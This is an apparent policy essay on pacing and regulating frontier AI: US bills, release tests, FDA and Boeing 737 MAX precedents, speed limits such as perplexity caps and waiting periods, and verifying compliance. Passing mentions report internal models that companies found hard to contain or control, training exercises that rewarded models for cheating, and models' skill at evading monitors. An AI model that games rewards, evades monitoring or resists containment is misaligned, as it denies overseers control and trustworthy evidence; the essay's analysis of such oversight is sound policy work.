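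The power to block a release can also be abused. In the summer of 2026, export controls shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models, after what Politico described as a "whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and executives. ARI (2026), an AI policy group, claimed in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, companies can need government approval even though the official program is voluntary, and they don't know how to get it. A company might respond by trying to win over officials when it should be improving its safeguards.

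This explains why the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both limit the power they give the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days on a final one, renewable only with fresh evidence. No other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, or about $27 million a day, a single violation could cost more than a third of its revenue for as long as it lasted.

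Anthropic's draft would require a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, before a judge could stop a model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. According to Politico, no AI incident reported by the time of its article appeared to have done that much harm. But because the threshold concerns future harm, a judge could still stop a model after a minor incident that revealed a larger danger.

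The word "imminent" is harder to apply. A test might show that a model could help an expert make a biological weapon, without any sign that an expert was about to try. Judges would disagree about whether that risk was imminent. Politico's account also gives the size of the harm but not how likely it must be, so it is unclear whether a 1% chance of a thousand deaths would count.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would instead judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard could allow a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one. Companies would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the benefits, and most of the people bearing the risk would have no say.

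### Where the bills stand

Congress had passed none of these proposals when Americans voted in November 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. LegiScan's page *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act that month as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Great American AI Act never got beyond a discussion draft under that name. Politico's report on Anthropic's draft did not identify anyone who planned to introduce it.

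Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported doubts that senators would introduce a bill before the election. One obstacle was that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

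Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. The new majority may favor stricter tests, but some Democrats have opposed overriding state AI laws, which both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would do in part.

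### Models that stay inside the company

A company can avoid a release test by using a model only internally. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company could use a new model throughout its own offices without publishing the report required at deployment. The bill would still require large developers to explain how they decide to use a model internally and to report catastrophic risks from that use, and an emergency order could stop it. Anthropic's framework would include internal models in a company's six-monthly risk report if they were substantially riskier than its public ones, but a dangerous model could be in use for months before the next report.

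In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest could be released safely, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A strict release test could make keeping models internal more attractive, since a company would avoid the test and still be able to use the model in its research.

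A release test delays the first-mover reward from customers, but it does little about a compounding lead, because a company can use its model to speed up its own research as soon as the model works. Suppose two companies each finish a model on the same day and have to wait 30 days for the test. The leader's model doubles the speed of its research, so it makes 60 days of ordinary progress during the wait. The other company's weaker model speeds up its research by half, so it makes 45. The leader has gained 15 days before either company can sell its model.

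Lawmakers could require the test before a company used a model internally. Testers would then have to test many more models, including some the company would never have sold, and a shortage of staff would matter even more. OpenAI's blueprint suggests periodic outside assessments of internal models and of progress toward recursive self-improvement, which would need fewer tests but could miss a model introduced between assessments. Even a perfect internal test would only keep dangerous models out of use, and a model that passed could speed up its developer's research as much as one that failed.

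## What approval before sale did in medicines and aviation

People who want compulsory tests for AI often point to medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the White House's top economic adviser, suggested releasing AI models only once they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). President Trump rejected this approach in the order he signed in June, as Just Security noted, but Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for it again in October (Shibu, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026).

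Approval before sale made some safety shortcuts unprofitable for drug and aircraft makers, but it did less to stop them from racing than the comparison with AI implies. Drug makers went on racing in other ways, and Boeing raced within the approval process itself.

### What American drug law changed

Before 1938 an American company could sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. To show how weak the law was, the FDA assembled an exhibition of legal products, which a reporter called "The American Chamber of Horrors". According to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, the exhibition included Banbar, a worthless treatment for diabetes, and Radithor, a tonic containing radium that slowly killed its users.

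In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug, which it hoped would appeal to children. Nobody had tested the solvent, a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. The solvent killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it didn't.

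Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made companies show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But if the FDA did not object within a set time, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug. Companies submitted more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years, according to FDA's *Part III*.

One of the later applications was for thalidomide, a sedative. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly judged the evidence incomplete, which restarted the review period each time, and the agency never approved the application. Companies sold the drug in other countries, where thousands of babies were born with severe deformities. This is better evidence for requiring approval than most, because we can compare what happened with and without the same drug on sale, though the outcome depended heavily on one stubborn reviewer.

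In 1962 Congress tightened the law, requiring companies to prove that a drug was not only safe but effective, and to wait for the FDA to approve it before selling it. The agency also gained more control over trials and factories, and had to review whether the drugs introduced since 1938 worked.

These laws required every competitor to prove safety. Suppose one company would test a drug for three years and its rival would test a similar drug for one. Without a legal requirement, the rival gets to market two years earlier. If the law demands evidence that takes three years to collect, the rival gains nothing by stopping after one. But the Mercatus Center puts the cost of this proof at over $1.1 billion, with more than a decade of research and development before a company applies.

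Fewer than 2% of the drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 later came off the market, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. The low rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many dangerous drugs companies would have sold without the law, or how many approved drugs cause harm that nobody has noticed.

### Where the drug race went

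Requiring approval before sale did not remove the reward for reaching the market first. An American patent normally lasts 20 years from the application, and drug companies usually apply long before they finish their trials. Each month they save on trials and review gives them another month of sales before cheap copies arrive. For a drug that earns $1 billion a year, six extra months are worth $500 million. Since 1984 companies have been able to recover some, but not all, of the patent time they lose to trials and review.

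A patent would make a company hurry even if it had no rivals. Rivals add to the pressure, because the first company with a new kind of treatment can win over doctors before the others arrive.

Companies can finish trials sooner by measuring something that changes quickly, such as tumor size, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. The FDA accepts this for some serious diseases. More than one in ten new drugs approved since 1992 were approved this way, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Over half of the products the FDA approved between 1980 and 2022 had some special designation or faster route. Racing between companies is only part of the reason, since Congress and the FDA created these routes partly to get treatments to very sick people sooner.

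Companies also pressed for faster decisions. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge them fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency set itself deadlines of six months for priority drugs and twelve months (later ten) for most others, and aimed to meet them for 90% of drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

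The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed these goals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals clustered just before the deadline. Once the deadlines applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, the approval rate had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak.

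### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted how many in each group later needed a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, or were withdrawn for safety reasons.

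KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the FDA found mistakes in the data and Carpenter issued corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had one of these problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The odds of a problem (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were therefore about 3.4 times as high for the drugs approved near a deadline. Before the correction, the percentages were 14% and 3%, an odds ratio of about 5.

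These percentages amount to only about 24 drugs with serious problems, so a few errors make a large difference. Carpenter admitted he had missed four or five black box warnings, and said "a whole bunch" were missing from the FDA's own records.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and allowed for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved near a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. A comparison with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992 supported the result. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that officials hurried the last steps, such as agreeing on warnings and plans to manage a drug's risks.

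Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no statistically significant link, which leaves the harm from deadlines plausible but unproven. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency's reputation was at stake in the dispute, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong.

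Other evidence suggests that reviewers can rush without any commercial pressure. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. About 15% of a year's American approvals come in December, compared with 8% if they were spread evenly. Drugs approved in these surges later caused more hospitalizations and deaths. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports that the three economists found no sign that December's drugs were harder to review, or that companies had timed their applications to benefit. They think reviewers simply want to finish their pending work.

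An AI testing agency could face the same temptation. If Congress cut the agency's budget whenever it ran late, the agency would lose money right away, while the harm from a bad approval might take years to appear.

### How regulators certify an airliner

In the United States, the FAA approves aircraft in stages. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which safety rules apply to a new design. The manufacturer then shows through calculations, laboratory tests and test flights that the design meets them. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a type certificate, which covers the design. The factory and each finished plane need separate approval.

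A manufacturer that updates an old design can apply for an amended certificate. It then concentrates on what has changed, and can often keep older features that today's rules would not allow in a new design. This saves years of work but also gives the manufacturer a reason to present a change as minor.

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays them.

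### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new plane. But in July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus jets, and within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on that design. It received its amended certificate in March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

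The committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes how competition with Airbus shaped the project. Boeing wanted airlines to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required that training. Southwest's first order was for 150 planes, so the requirement would have cost Boeing $150 million on that contract alone.

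The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without action by the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

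Boeing employees worried that if they described MCAS as a new function, the FAA might require more certification work and training. The company later got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had by then made the system much more powerful.

Delegating checks to Boeing employees made this easier to hide. Several of the employees who were checking the plane for the FAA knew about the ten-second response, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure.

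In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing another 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane.

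*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee also criticized production pressure and the divided loyalties of the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, so it isn't a bipartisan verdict. Some of the engineering mistakes might have happened without competition from Airbus. But the decision to avoid simulator training is a clear case of racing, because Boeing kept information from pilots to sell a more competitive plane.

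Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX had complied with the rules. If they were right, the approval process failed to keep an unsafe aircraft out of service even though Boeing had met its requirements.

### What changed afterwards

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time they show too high an angle, and can't overpower the pilots. Pilots must also train in a simulator, so Boeing lost the advantage it had tried to protect.

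The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, gives the FAA more say over which company employees act on its behalf, and penalizes managers who interfere with them. It also requires the FAA to reconsider its assumptions about how quickly pilots respond.

The law kept delegation because the FAA still lacked the staff to do without it. It also set a deadline after which new planes would need a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing did not get two more versions of the MAX certified in time, and in 2022 Congress exempted them in exchange for other safety improvements. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The FAA responded by limiting how many MAX planes Boeing could build each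 month.

### Conditions for approval to work

Approval restrained racing best where regulators could measure the harm. A drug trial can compare deaths among patients who took the drug with deaths among those who didn't. But if a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of turning up at least one case. The FDA can take a drug off the market when more cases appear, but nobody can recall an AI model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

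Dangerous abilities in AI are harder to measure than a medicine's side effects. The Cato Institute (2026) complained in July that officials had held back several models although "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Hacking is the most promising exception, since testers can see whether a model breaks into a system. Just Security argues that the government's new hacking benchmark could support a compulsory review. *Certified Safe* (2024) favors seriously considering approval for frontier AI, but lists several preparations that governments should pursue first.

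The reviewer also has to be independent and have enough staff. Drug makers paid about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs in 2008, but they couldn't choose their reviewer, whereas Boeing employed many of its own reviewers. AI companies are closer to Boeing's situation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select, though that overlooks the government's voluntary tests. The $100 million a year proposed for CAISI is less than a sixth of what the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs in 2008, but CAISI would have far fewer products to examine.

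Finally, the regulator has to control the whole market. Airbus needs FAA approval to sell to American airlines, and Boeing needs European approval to sell in Europe, so neither can avoid the rules by being foreign. A Chinese AI developer can do without American customers more easily, particularly if its government supports it. Also, an unapproved drug mainly endangers the people who take it, whereas criminals could use an unapproved Chinese model to attack Americans who don't use it.

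Approval before sale would also miss the AI models that companies use only internally. Drug law once had a similar gap. Before the review of thalidomide was finished, its American distributor gave more than two million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research, and some of their patients had babies with deformities. Companies now need the FDA's permission before they test a new drug on people, and aircraft makers need the FAA's before they fly a prototype. The equivalent for AI would be approval before internal use.

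## Speed limits on AI development

Under Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, developers stop only after a model fails a test, whereas a speed limit would apply to every frontier model all the time. A model that passed a test for internal use could still speed up work on its successor, and a speed limit would slow that work down.

Governments or companies could cap the computing power used in training, the share of AI research that AI does, or the measured capability of models, or they could require a minimum time between models. Computing power is the easiest to measure. Capability is closer to the danger, but people disagree about how to measure it.

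### Training compute

A government could cap the number of operations in a single training run, or let that number grow by no more than a certain factor each year. Officials could estimate the size of a run from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

The main weakness of capping computing power is that better algorithms let a company do more with the same amount. Suppose, for illustration, that companies use 4 times as much computing power each year, and that better algorithms let them do 3 times as much with each operation. Their effective computing power then grows 12-fold a year. A cap that let computing power only double each year would still leave 6-fold growth, so progress that used to take 12 months would take almost 17. Even freezing computing power would leave 3-fold growth.

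A fixed cap can also miss the models it is meant to catch. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models to cover. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many had taken far fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier.

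Companies can also make a model more capable after its main training run. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining, the first stage of training, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer when they answer.

Another option is to cap the computing power a company uses for all its research into more capable models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, prefers this kind of cap to Amodei's proposals. The company could still use its other chips to serve customers or do safety research. It might cheat by relabeling capabilities research as safety research, since work that makes a model better at following instructions could pass as either.

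### Time between models

A government could set a minimum time between training runs, or make companies wait before using a new model in their own research. The second rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement.

For example, suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, and that building a model takes 120 days at the original speed. A company that has just finished a model would complete three more in about 169 days if it could use each one immediately. If it had to wait before using each new model in its research, research would still accelerate, but later. The three models would take about 183 days with a 14-day wait and about 227 days with a 60-day wait.

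Inspectors would need records of which models the research staff had used. A company could try to get around the rule in several ways:

- It could release many small updates, none of which counted as a significant advance.
- It could use a half-trained version in its research before the waiting period began.
- It could train an older model on the new one's answers and use the older model instead.

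A careful definition of "new model" could deal with each of these, but only if its authors thought of them in advance.

### AI's share of the research

A rule could also require people to keep doing some minimum share of AI research. Suppose AI finishes its share almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes 5 times as fast if AI does 80% of the work, 10 times as fast at 90%, and 20 times as fast at 95%. If regulators capped AI's share at 80% but underestimated it by 10 points, research could go twice as fast as they intended.

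The share of research done by AI is hard to define, let alone measure. An AI system might write nearly all the code for an experiment that a person designed, and reasonable people could put its share at 30% or 90%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Publishing these figures would be useful even without a limit, but a limit would give a company a reason to let employees approve work they had barely read and count it as human research.

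### Measured capability

The most direct approach is to limit what models can do. One common measure is the length of the tasks they can complete, judged by how long a skilled person would need. If this length doubled every four months, models would go from one-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks in two years. With a limit of one doubling every eight months, they would reach only 8-hour tasks in that time.

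Those rates are illustrative too. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, started rising about 90% faster in April 2024. After the first reasoning models appeared that September, Epoch AI measured a steady rise of 14 points a year, so a limit of 7 points would have halved the pace. Progress may have sped up again. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

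A company close to the limit could test its model badly, for instance by giving it too little time or poor tools. If the limit covered only released models, the company could also keep its best models out of the count by not releasing them. 机器之心 points out that a chart Anthropic recently published included three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

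### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

OpenAI favors a limit that the companies would adopt together. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) after pretraining. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

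OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it 47%.

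Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

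Altman endorsed the idea. On November 30, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". But their essay named no outside body to check compliance, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit. One is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The table combines figures from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese summary of Kaplan's article; The Rupture Brief; and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed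 Limit* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal capability index.

| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on a model's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on loss alone might therefore have allowed most of the progress made in that time.

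Kaplan's second objection is that a company could worsen its loss at almost no cost without making the model weaker. The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A badly designed training exercise can reward a model for cheating, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

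The companies' losses aren't comparable yet either. Each measures loss on its own private code, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token. For example, if two models each have a total loss of 90 on a passage, one that divides it into 100 tokens scores 0.9 per token, and one that divides it into 120 scores 0.75. Measuring loss per character on the same texts would fix this. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could easily assemble suitable texts.

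Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to any word containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would do more good than harm, because the companies could improve it once it existed.

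### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's first steps

Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes legislation instead of an agreement between companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Besides the rules on testing and embedded evaluators, two of the proposal's principles would directly limit the speed of AI development.

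One proposal is a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may be able to do this soon and that no company should allow it. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

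The other principle, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, would use capability thresholds. The government could block a company from training or deploying a model that crossed a threshold unless the company had improved its safety and security to match. This fits the aim better than a fixed wait because a company that solved its safety problems quickly could move on. But someone has to judge whether the improvements are sufficient, and the company will usually know more than the judge.

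Anthropic has begun some of this voluntarily. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though staff can use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls this an experiment, and the period may grow. Besides postponing its next training run, according to Parekh and The Straits Times, the company has:

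- begun moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of several dozen who had already moved
- delayed the full internal use of one frontier model
- paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse
- found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Lifland estimated how much waits of different lengths would delay two milestones if companies kept to those waits as AI took over AI research. The estimates are medians, and Lifland calls those for the longer wait highly uncertain.

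| Wait before research use | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement to an AI model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. In the same forecasting model, postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. That figure may be a slight underestimate. Amodei considers six weeks a lot in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a delay can erase much of one company's lead while hardly slowing the field.

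### How a limit affects a compounding lead

In the earlier example of a 30-day release test, the leading company gained 15 days on its rival because it could use its better model for research during the test. If the rule also barred that use, both companies would keep working at their old speeds until day 31, when the leader could start using its new model and regain its advantage.

A binding cap on capability would have a broader effect. A company whose AI could do two years of research in one would still have to wait before training the more capable model that this research made possible. While the cap held, its rivals wouldn't have to fear that it was about to pull away, so they'd have less reason to skimp on safety.

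A speed limit works only if it binds every company near the front of the race. If Anthropic alone waits 14 days, it gives its rivals up to 14 days to catch up.

### Objections to slowing down

Slower progress delays AI's benefits. In the task-length example, AI takes four years instead of two to improve 64-fold, so a medical discovery that depended on that improvement could come two years late. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, many people could die because of a delay. But he also thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By this argument, a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

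Supporters often have a mild slowdown in mind. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, wants a temporary slowdown, with progress still "much faster than even today's rate". The public would lose particularly little from a waiting period, since a company could sell a model to customers before using it in its own research.

A harder objection is that foreign developers would catch up. Parekh reports that Amodei estimates the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Suppose the lead is nine months and a limit halves American progress, while Chinese developers continue at the previous American pace. The lead would be gone in 18 months. If export controls on advanced chips held Chinese developers to three-quarters of that pace, the lead would last three years.

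The three-quarters figure is only an assumption, but it shows why Amodei wants tighter export controls along with a speed limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the three export-control bills that Amodei endorses (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, so they might slow down somewhat if American companies did. A domestic limit could still turn a comfortable lead into a close race, and racing tends to be most dangerous when the race is close.

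Another objection is that a speed limit would keep the leaders ahead, but this depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 on some scale, a challenger's is 50, and each may at most double its capability every year. If both grew as fast as allowed, they would reach 400 and 200 after two years, and the challenger would still be half as capable as the leader. If the rule set one ceiling of 400 for every company, the challenger could catch up. A shared ceiling like the one OpenAI proposes is therefore fairer to companies that are behind, but several companies could be equally capable when the ceiling rises.

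Finally, companies can stockpile chips and ideas during a slowdown and use them all when the limit ends. If a company's supply of computing power grew 4-fold a year but the limit only let it double the amount it used for training each year, then after two years its supply would have grown 16-fold and its use 4-fold. Ending the limit would allow an immediate 4-fold jump in use. Larsen and colleagues explain that a cap on perplexity also builds up unused algorithms, which employees could leak or spies could steal, and that a waiting period builds up unused capability.

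They reply that such a stock makes a limit harmful only if the damage from the later surge outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Officials could also raise the limit gradually or keep it in place. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict work on better pretraining algorithms as well, but this would require inspectors to tell which ideas researchers were working on.

### Too much or too little

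In September 2026, President Trump and his adviser David Sacks rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. Parekh writes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had backed the call within hours, but that Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed and officials in Washington then called it a hoax. Companies can adopt limits without the administration's support, as Anthropic has, but they can't force a rival to join.

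Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz calls the safety standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that spreading it justifies racing to superintelligence. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, Anthropic's 14-day wait slows the car to 85 km/h, when the driver should stop.

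Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help a lot, but that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view, a domestic speed limit can't be enough, and the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

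## Checking that companies keep to an agreement

A company that obeys a speed limit loses ground to any rival that secretly ignores it. Before trusting the limit, the company needs to know that someone would catch a cheater before it gained a lead that the others could no longer close. Checks can miss small breaches and still provide this assurance, but even a thorough report can't provide it if it arrives a year late.

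### What a rival or regulator needs to see

Different limits require different evidence:

- Computing power in use covers how many chips a company runs, and how it divides them between research, customers and safety work. Inspectors need that division to enforce a cap on research.
- Training runs under way matter for any cap on the size of a run or minimum time between models. Inspectors need to know when each run started and how large it is.
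- Use of AI in research means which models the research staff use, and since when. A waiting period before research use depends on these dates.
- Safeguards in place include the security around a model's weights, the monitoring of AI agents and the results of safety tests.

Outsiders can learn little about whether a company is keeping to an agreement by watching its product launches. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that if a company never releases a model, the most useful date is the day when most of its employees could start using it. Only the company knows that date.

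### Published reports

Published reports are the least intrusive method, because the company decides what goes into them and can leave out its trade secrets. They can still be informative. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that an unreleased internal model scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

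But readers can't check what the company left out. In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but a rival would have learned much more from the private version about whether Anthropic was about to cross a limit of two.

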